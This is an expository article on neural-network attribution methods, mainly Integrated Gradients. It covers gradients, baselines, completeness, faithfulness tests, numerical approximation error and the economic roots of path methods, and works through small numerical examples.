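# Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM: what they compute, how they differ from gradient-based optimisation, and how far they can be trusted

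## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining individual predictions of a trained neural network. Given an input, such as a photograph, and an output, such as the network's score for "dog", each method uses derivatives of the network to estimate which parts of the input the output depends on. Integrated Gradients returns a number for every input feature, such as a pixel, while Grad-CAM returns a coarse heatmap over the image. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published Grad-CAM in 2016, and Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan of Google introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017.

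People want such explanations because a network can give the right answer for a bad reason. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite the example of a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Good accuracy on similar photographs would hide this fault. A heatmap might reveal it, but only if the heatmap reflects what the network computes, and most of the dispute over these methods is about whether it does.

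### The network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function that takes in numbers (three colour intensities per pixel for a photograph) and outputs one number per class, called a logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attribution method explains a single number, the score, which may be a logit or a probability. The choice matters because the two can change independently. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits. However, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) notes that a unit that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities.

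A network computes its logits from the input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. The responses of one filter form another grid, called a feature map, so a layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps.

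A toy network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to show the arithmetic:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- score = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 4h₃

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 the hidden units take the values 3, 3 and 0, and the score is 9 − 6 + 0 = 3.

The partial derivative of the score with respect to x₁ is the rate at which the score changes when x₁ changes slightly and x₂ is held fixed. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all inputs in one backward pass. It starts at the score and follows every route back to the input, multiplying by each weight and by the slope of each ReLU (1 if the unit is active, 0 if it is not), then adds up the results. For x₁, the route through h₁ gives 3 × 1, the route through h₂ gives −2 × 2, and the route through h₃ gives 0 because that unit is inactive, so the derivative is −1. For x₂, the derivative is 3 × 1 + (−2) × (−1)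 = 5. Together, these derivatives form the input gradient, (−1, 5). Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, which attribution holds fixed.

### A contribution needs a comparison

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one per feature. Each aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction at an input x, relative to a second input x′, called the baseline. They justify the baseline by noting that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind a situation in which the cause was absent. A network has no built-in input that represents absence, since every pixel has a value and zero means black. Someone therefore has to choose the baseline, and for object recognition the paper uses a black image.

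An example in Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how much an attribution can depend on the baseline, even when the function, input and score stay the same. Let the score be x₁ × x₂ and the input (1, 1), so that the score is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), both features have changed, and changing only one would have left the score at 0, so an even split of ½ and ½ is the natural answer. Against the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, so it gets all the credit.

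A baseline alone does not determine the contributions either. Requiring them to add up to the change in score gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, and Wang and colleagues point out that such a system has infinitely many solutions. Attribution methods differ largely in the further conditions they impose to pick one. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading any of these solutions as a causal effect. How a prediction would respond to an outside intervention on a feature is a separate question, which can't be answered without assumptions about how the data arise.

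### Slope and contribution in a linear model

Even for a linear model, "how important is this feature?" has two reasonable answers. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If an investor puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the model predicts $115,000.

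| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Gradient (the weight) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution (weight × amount, zero baseline) | $105,000 | $10,000 |

The gradient for x₂ is almost ten times the gradient for x₁, so the next dollar should go into x₂. But x₁ contributes over nine-tenths of the total, so ranking the inputs by contribution gives the opposite order, and both rankings are correct. The contributions also depend on the baseline. Compared with an investor who put $100,000 into x₁ and nothing into x₂, the whole $10,000 difference comes from x₂.

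The literature uses "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient "local" and the contribution "global", since the gradient describes only small changes around the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the labels, because a linear model's weights are the same for every input while the products of weight and input vary.

In a deep network, the slope also varies from point to point, so the slope at the input may be a poor guide to the total change in the score from the baseline. It can even be zero for a feature that raised the score earlier on the path from the baseline to the input. This is called saturation, and it motivated Integrated Gradients.

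### From gradients to pictures

Simonyan and colleagues applied the linear idea to image classifiers. Near a given image, a linear (first-order Taylor) approximation describes the logit well, and its weights are the partial derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. They compute these derivatives in one backward pass, take their absolute values, keep the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and display the result as an image.

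They interpreted bright pixels as those where the smallest change would affect the score most, and expected these pixels to lie on the object. The mathematics guarantees only the sensitivity. To test the location, they turned the maps into bounding boxes with the help of a colour-segmentation step and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, without any bounding boxes. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are, but this result doesn't show that they mark what the logit depends on.

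Taking absolute values also removes the sign. In the toy network the map would be (1, 5), which doesn't show that raising x₁ lowers the score.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative, keeping its sign, by the feature's own value, which gives a result closer to a contribution than a slope. In the toy network this gives 2 × (−1) = −2 and 1 × 5 = 5, which sum to exactly the score of 3 because the network has no biases. In general, as Shrikumar and colleagues describe it, the product is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero, since it extrapolates the slope at the input all the way to zero. In a linear model, the products are the values in the contribution column of the table above.

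Multiplying the gradient by the input makes attribution maps look sharper, but Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the original image. A pixel with value zero gets zero attribution whatever its gradient, and where the gradient is roughly uniform, the product is nearly a copy of the image.

### Guided Backpropagation

Changing the backward pass itself produced even sharper pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had introduced a "deconvolution" procedure that runs from a chosen unit back to the image to show what excites that unit. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) observed in *Striving for Simplicity* that this procedure differs from ordinary backpropagation at the ReLUs. Backpropagation lets a signal through if the unit was active on the forward pass, whereas deconvolution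 lets it through if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward pass. They proposed Guided Backpropagation, which requires both conditions, to block negative signals from units that decrease the output being studied.

The toy network shows the effect. The signal that reaches each hidden unit from the score is its weight there: 3, −2 and 4.

| | Forward value before ReLU | Arriving signal | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
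|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h₂ | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Result for x₁** | | | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| **Result for x₂** | | | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Guided Backpropagation gives both inputs a value of 3, yet raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score from 3 to 2.9. The procedure has discarded h₂, the unit through which x₁ lowers the score, so its result is not the derivative of the score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result an "imputed version" of a gradient. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, states that a pixel stands out only if some path from it to the output has every unit active and every partial derivative positive. Wang and colleagues consider the method's failure to show negative influence a clear drawback. The pictures are nonetheless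 crisp and easy to recognise, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The crispness of a heatmap is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets the standard that a faithful heatmap should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

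*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a routine that traces outlines in any picture without a trained model or training data. The output looks strikingly like several published kinds of map. Viewers who see the outline of a bird in a heatmap will readily conclude that the network responded to the bird, even though an edge detector can draw the same outline without a network.

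Better human performance with the maps doesn't show that the maps are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text model that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether a map matches the model's workings would not need the map. They also reject the demand that explanations be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs, and one counterexample proves little. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs.

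### Why a strange map is hard to diagnose

Suppose the map for "boat" highlights the water. The network may rely on water, in which case the map is faithful and the model is at fault, or the method may have produced an artefact. Blanking out the highlighted pixels and checking whether the score drops can't settle which, because a photograph with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated these possibilities. Comparing the map with human-drawn boxes around objects does not help either, since context can be evidence too. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf.

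Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with a simpler method, which blanks one pixel at a time, on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high values to the empty middle of the digit, and the simpler method did not. A person might well prefer the Integrated Gradients map, because a hole in the middle is what makes a zero. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order each map suggested, which method changed the score more depended on how many pixels they deleted. The simpler method had the larger effect at first, and Integrated Gradients overtook it only after about 20 pixels.

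*XAI-Units* (2025) builds models whose correct attributions are known in advance. This removes the doubt about the model, but the "correct" attributions still depend on a baseline, which is zero unless stated otherwise. For ordinary networks, the correct attributions are unknown. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

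The proxies can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three accepted measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An invented review classifier shows how two of them can disagree. Its probability of "positive" is 0.6 if the review contains "superb" or "excellent" (or both), plus 0.3 if it contains "gripping", so a review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation picks out "superb" and a rival picks out "gripping". Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the chosen word is kept, and it favours "superb", which preserves 0.6 against 0.3 for "gripping". Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when only the chosen word is deleted, and it favours "gripping", because deleting that word lowers the score by 0.3, while deleting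 "superb" changes nothing as long as "excellent" is still there. Neither measure is mistaken, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever picks a measure should justify it by the use at hand. For someone worried that a classifier relies on the snow behind the wolves, the deletion measure is more relevant, provided no second cue stands in for the snow.

Sundararajan and colleagues responded differently to the failure of empirical tests, by listing properties, or axioms, that any acceptable attribution should have and looking for a method that satisfies them. Wang and colleagues agree that such axioms are desirable but doubt that they are enough to make an explanation meaningful.

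## What does Integrated Gradients compute?

One of the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues demand of an attribution method covers a very simple case. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The input gradient fails this requirement when the score saturates. Their example is a network with one input and one ReLU:

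f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, x must account for the whole rise from 0 to 1 because it is the only feature. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so it includes the part where the score rose. In this example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the score.

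### The formula

With many features, the method moves all of them from baseline to input together, along a straight line. A number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on the line, and the point there is x′ + α(x − x′). With a black baseline, these points are darkened copies of the photograph: at α = 0.3, every pixel has 30% of its final intensity. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

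Here F is the score. The integral runs over an interval of length 1, so it equals the average partial derivative along the line. The factor in front is the feature's change from its baseline, and it converts the average slope into units of score. A feature whose value equals its baseline therefore gets an attribution of zero, however steep the slope.

Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function whose output lies between 0 and 1, as a softmax probability does, but the formula applies equally to a logit.

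In a linear model the slope never changes, so the formula reduces to weight times difference from the baseline, as in the investment example. The toy network of the previous section behaves the same way on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). There h₁ and h₂ are always active and h₃ never is, so the gradient is (−1, 5) throughout. Integrated Gradients therefore gives attributions of −2 and 5, the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree here because the network has no biases and the baseline is zero. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Hesse and colleagues with the general result that Integrated Gradients needs only a single forward and backward pass for such networks. Most networks have biases, and for them the two methods give different answers.

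### Why the attributions add up

Completeness, the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), follows from two standard results of calculus. Consider the score as a function of the position on the line alone:

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

As α increases, every feature moves at once, feature i at the rate xᵢ − xᵢ′. The chain rule adds up their effects on the score:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

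By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the formula for IGᵢ in each term. The two sides are equal, so

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The argument holds only if the score is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this condition, since a ReLU has a corner but no jump. If a model's output instead jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, its slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so every attribution would be 0 even though the output changed.

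Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is close to zero. If it is, the attributions sum to roughly the input's whole score, and a reader can largely ignore the baseline. Otherwise they sum only to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. For example, if a black baseline image gets a probability of 0.3 for a class and the photograph gets 0.9, the attributions sum to 0.6.

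### An example with two features

Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The score is 8 at the input and 0 at the baseline. On the line between them, x₁ = 2α and x₂ = 3α.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | x₂ + 1 | x₁ | |
| Its value on the line | 3α + 1 | 2α | |
| Its average on the line | 2.5 | 1 | |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 2 × 2.5 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 8 |
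| Its value at the input | 4 | 2 | |
| **Gradient times input** | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 14 |

Integrated Gradients splits the product term, which is worth 6, equally between the two features. The separate x₁ term is worth 2 and goes to x₁, so x₁ gets 3 + 2 = 5 and x₂ gets 3.

Gradient times input credits both features with the full 6 from the product, so its total is too high. In this example, its values of 8 and 6 are the effects of removing each feature alone. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 8 to 0, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 8 to 2. These effects can't serve as shares of a total because removing either feature reduces the product to zero.

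### The algorithm

For a real network, nobody can usually write down the integral in closed form, so software replaces it with an average over a finite number of points, m:

1. Interpolate: construct the m inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, 2, …, m.
2. Take gradients: run each of these inputs through the network and backpropagate from the score to the input.
3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
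4. Multiply each average by the feature's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − xᵢ′.
5. Check the sum: compare the total with F(x) − F(x′), and repeat with more points if the gap is too large.

The cost is about m forward and backward passes instead of one, although the network can process many of the points in parallel.

Step 1 divides the line into m intervals and takes the gradient at the far end of each, which introduces an error when the slope changes within an interval. In the two-feature example, both slopes increase with α, so the slope is steepest at the far end of each interval and the estimates are too high. With ten intervals, the attributions are 5.3 and 3.3, which sum to 8.6 instead of 8. With fifty, they are 5.06 and 3.06, which sum to 8.12. The error in each attribution is 3/m, so doubling m halves it.

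Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval works much better here. The slopes change at a constant rate, so their value at the midpoint equals their average. A single gradient at α = 0.5, which is (2.5, 1), therefore gives attributions of exactly 5 and 3.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. For a translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because that network is highly nonlinear.

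### How large is the numerical error?

Later measurements suggest that image classifiers can need more steps than the lower end of that range. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, applied the method to Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs that it classified correctly. They measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and F(x) − F(x′), as a share of the latter:

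| Number of steps | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced points | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Optimised points | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

They found that the gradients change fastest at around α = 0.1, where the darkened image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. With sixteen evenly spaced points, only one or two fall in that range. Their "optimised" version uses 200 images to estimate where the gradients change fastest, places more points there, and reuses these positions for every other image. This helps a lot when there are few steps, but hardly at all with 128.

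Swain and Singhi point out that the gap in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error in the individual attributions, because an overestimate for one feature can cancel an underestimate for another. For example, if F = x₁² − x₂² + x₃, the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the input is (1, 1, 1), the exact attributions are 1, −1 and 1. A single step of the algorithm gives 2, −2 and 1. Both sets sum to 1, so the check passes even though two of the three attributions have twice the correct magnitude.

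Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured this hidden error in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* by computing the integral exactly. Along a straight line, the gradient of a ReLU network stays constant until some unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every switching point on the line, takes one gradient in each resulting piece and weights it by the length of the piece. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), there are two pieces. For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the average number of pieces ranged from about 2,600 to 14,100.

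They then computed the usual approximate attributions, with just enough steps for their sum to be approximately right, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The mean error relative to the exact values was about 25% for one network, 24% for another and 45% for the largest. This is strong evidence against relying on the sum alone, although all three networks were fairly small.

The remedy did not take much computation. With the gradient taken at the near end of each interval, the networks needed between 137 and 269 evenly spaced steps on average to get within 5% of the exact attributions. Taking it at the far end worked about as well. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends, needed between 92 and 223 steps. (These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps.) Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule, although it was less accurate than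 the simpler sums on some images. In some cases, five steps happened to give very accurate results while four or six gave poor ones, so they counted a result as accurate only if it stayed within 5% when they used up to five more steps.

The midpoint rule has a better guarantee for smooth functions. Its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/m², so doubling the number of steps cuts the error bound to a quarter. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies a similar path integral to simulated populations, reports relative errors that fall from 0.4% with 5 steps to about 0.0001% with 300, consistent with this rate. The guarantee requires the slope to vary smoothly along the line, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks, where the slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

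Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each ReLU with a quadratic function, which makes the logit a polynomial in the input features. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points with different weights, integrates polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly with m points. Their networks for graph data have four quadratic blocks, so the logit has degree at most 16, its derivatives have degree at most 15, and eight gradients are enough. The midpoint calculation in the two-feature example is the same rule with m = 1. On five datasets, accuracy improved or stayed within a percentage point of that of ordinary networks. But a trained ReLU network has to be replaced before this approach can be used, and the integration is no longer exact if the score is a softmax probability.

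The number of steps therefore has to be found by trial for each model. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) explains a weather model with four steps by default. On the 50 predictions with the largest errors, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the change in the output, but some gaps exceeded 5%, and *GNN-VIEW* recommends eight steps where hardware allows. By contrast, *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

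Increasing the number of steps and checking whether the attributions change is a more direct test than checking their sum. Lucatelli and colleagues compare the maps from m and 2m steps. For a forecast during Hurricane Laura, they also compared four steps with 64, and the ranking of the most important inputs was the same except that two swapped places. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses a similar check for a related method that attributes the output to routes through the network. The error of an individual contribution at 64 steps, measured against its value at 512 steps, was at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

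### Negative attributions

An attribution is negative when the average slope and the feature's difference from the baseline have opposite signs. With a black baseline, no pixel can be darker than its baseline value, so a negative attribution means brightening the pixel lowered the score on average along the line.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The edges of lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones, so the researchers conclude that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. The interior matters too, since a negative attribution is still a contribution.

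The meaning of a negative attribution also depends on the score. In a classifier, it usually means that the input is evidence against the class, relative to the baseline. In the weather model of Lucatelli and colleagues, the baseline is the long-term average of every input, so a negative attribution for a temperature forecast means that the input lowers the forecast temperature relative to what the model would predict from average conditions.

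Removing a feature with a negative attribution can raise the score by a different amount than the size of the attribution. In the toy network, x₁ has an attribution of −2, but setting x₁ to zero raises the score by 4, from 3 to 7. This change activates the third hidden unit, which is inactive everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so Integrated Gradients does not include its effect.

Negative values also complicate totals. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. The −3% is a net total that could come from many tiny contributions or from large ones that nearly cancel. Feng and colleagues keep the signs when they add up the attributions for each graph node's features, which preserves completeness. Lucatelli and colleagues instead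 rank inputs by the sum of absolute values. This prevents opposite contributions from cancelling, but the sums no longer show the direction of the effect or add up to the change in the output.

### What a correct total leaves open

Completeness is useful when the score's numerical value matters. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer might want to know how much each fact about them adds to the price. But completeness doesn't guarantee an informative map, because a method that produced a uniform grey map by giving every pixel an equal share of the change in score would also satisfy it.

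Large contributions that cancel can also fill a map without affecting the total. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found this in three standard image classifiers. As the input moved from the baseline to the image, the logit typically rose early and then levelled off. In Inception-v3, it had completed 90% of its rise at α = 0.28 on average. Splitting the integral at that point gives two maps that add up to the full one. The second map accounts for only 10% of the change in the logit, but its absolute values added up to about 2.5 times those of the first map, and to about 1.8 times in the other two networks.

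This is surprising, since Integrated Gradients was meant to avoid the flat region where the input gradient is uninformative. It can happen because, by the chain rule, the score is flat whenever the terms in g′(α) sum to zero, even if the individual terms are not zero. If F = x₁ − x₂ and both features rise together from 0 to 1, the score stays at 0, but the attributions are 1 and −1. In Inception-v3, the slopes were smaller in the flat region than during the rise, but they stayed well above zero over a longer stretch of the line.

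Miglani and colleagues have some evidence that these contributions are noise. The maps from the flat region looked more scattered, changed more when the image was slightly perturbed, and did worse in a test that deletes pixels in order of attribution. They propose stopping the integral once the score has completed most of its rise, and advise users either way to plot the score and the size of the gradients along the line. *IDGI* (2023) claims more generally that every step along the line has a component that leaves the score unchanged, and that the attributions from this component are noise. But cancellation alone doesn't show that attributions are noise. In the example of x₁ − x₂, the values 1 and −1 describe the function correctly, and a method that discarded them would miss that the score depends on both features.

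The choice of score affects how much the flat region contributes. If p is the probability of the class, the gradient of p includes the gradient of the class's own logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so using the probability as the score can suppress gradients from the region where the network is already nearly certain. But Miglani and colleagues warn that this does not always work, because the network may level off at a lower probability, where the factor is larger.

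Even without numerical error or noise, two reasonable methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller feature, so the score rises only with x₁, and Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole change of 1 and x₂ nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all the orders. Whichever feature switches second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Setting either feature back to zero would reduce the score to zero, which supports the equal split, but a small increase in x₂ at the input would change nothing, which supports giving x₁ all the credit. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results "somewhat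 subjective".

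## Why the straight path, and what should the baseline be?

The two answers for min(x₁, x₂) come from different routes between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the term "path method" for any method that picks a route and adds up the gradient along it. If γ(α) is the point on the route at position α, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, the attribution of feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

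γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. On the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − xᵢ′, which gives Integrated Gradients. The chain-rule argument for completeness works for other smooth paths too, so the path affects only how the total is divided among the features.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the score x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always fill the unit square, so they sum to 1. The diagonal gives ½ to each input, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂.

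For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the routes give these results:

| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together, in a straight line | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley–Shubik) | ½ | ½ |

In the third row, x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ is still 0, so the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ rises. We need a reason from outside the calculation to prefer one row over another.

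### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues look for that reason in six axioms. Two are familiar from the previous section: completeness, and the rule that a feature gets a nonzero attribution if it alone differs from the baseline and the score changes, which they call sensitivity (a). The other four are:

- **Sensitivity (b)**, or "dummy": a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
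- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- **Symmetry preservation:** suppose that swapping two features never changes the function. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Implementation invariance rules out methods whose scores depend on how a network computes its function. For example, ReLU(x) and 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are the same function, and both have a gradient of 1 at x = 3. Guided Backpropagation gives 1 for the first network but 2 for the second, because it blocks the negative signal from the subtracted term. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards layer by layer, also violate this axiom.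 These methods replace derivatives with differences over large steps, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

### The straight path in economics

Economists had used the straight path for decades to share costs. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the underlying theory for games with a continuum of players. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (Billera, Heath and Raanan, 1978) applied it to dividing the cost of telephone services that an organisation buys in bulk among the many small users who pay for them. Samet and Tauman report that Cornell University adopted the method for its internal billing.

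*An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) illustrates the method with a transport problem. Two depots hold 20 units each, and two destinations need 20 each. Sending a unit from the cheap depot costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. Sending it from the expensive depot costs 1,000 to destination 1 and 1,500 to destination 2. The cheapest plan supplies destination 2 from the cheap depot and destination 1 from the expensive one, at a total cost of 300 + 20,000 = 20,300.

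Charging each destination for its own deliveries would make destination 1 pay 20,000, although it is cheaper to reach from either depot. Charging every unit at the cost of one more unit does not work either, because those marginal costs are 1,000 and 1,005, and the destinations would pay 40,100 in total, almost twice the actual cost. Gradient times input has the same error because it extrapolates the slope at the input.

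Aumann–Shapley prices average the marginal cost while both orders grow together from zero. Until each order reaches 10 units, the cheap depot can serve both, at marginal costs of 10 and 15. From then on, every unit requires a delivery from the expensive depot, so the marginal costs are 1,000 and 1,005. The averages over the whole path are 505 and 510 per unit, so the destinations pay 10,100 and 10,200, which sum to exactly 20,300.

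Samet and colleagues credit two pairs of economists with showing independently that five axioms uniquely determine these prices when the cost function is smooth:

1. The prices cover the total cost exactly.
2. The prices for the sum of two cost functions are the sums of their prices.
3. If producing more never costs less, no price is negative.
4. Goods with the same effect on cost have the same price.
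5. A change of units changes the prices accordingly.

The third axiom has no counterpart in the 2017 list for neural networks, and this gap later caused trouble.

### Where the uniqueness claims fail

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight path by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Researchers later found counterexamples to both claims.

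For the first step, they rely on *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004), which represents additive cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that Friedman's theorem assumes smooth cost functions that never decrease as demand grows, and cost shares that are never negative. A network's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and ReLUs can make it non-smooth. The theorem also covers only averages of monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction.

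Without the ban on negative shares, paths with detours also satisfy the four axioms. Suppose the score is x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 0). A path can raise x₂ to 1, raise x₁ to 1, then lower x₂ back to 0. On this path, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets −1, which sum to the correct total of 0. But x₂ has the same value at both ends, and increasing either feature never lowers the score within the unit square, so no average of monotone paths could give x₂ a negative attribution.

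The same detour shows that a method can satisfy completeness without satisfying sensitivity (a), although completeness does imply sensitivity (a) for monotone paths. The score x₁(1 − x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points, which differ only in x₁. But the detour attributes the whole change to x₂, because the score rises only when x₂ returns to 0.

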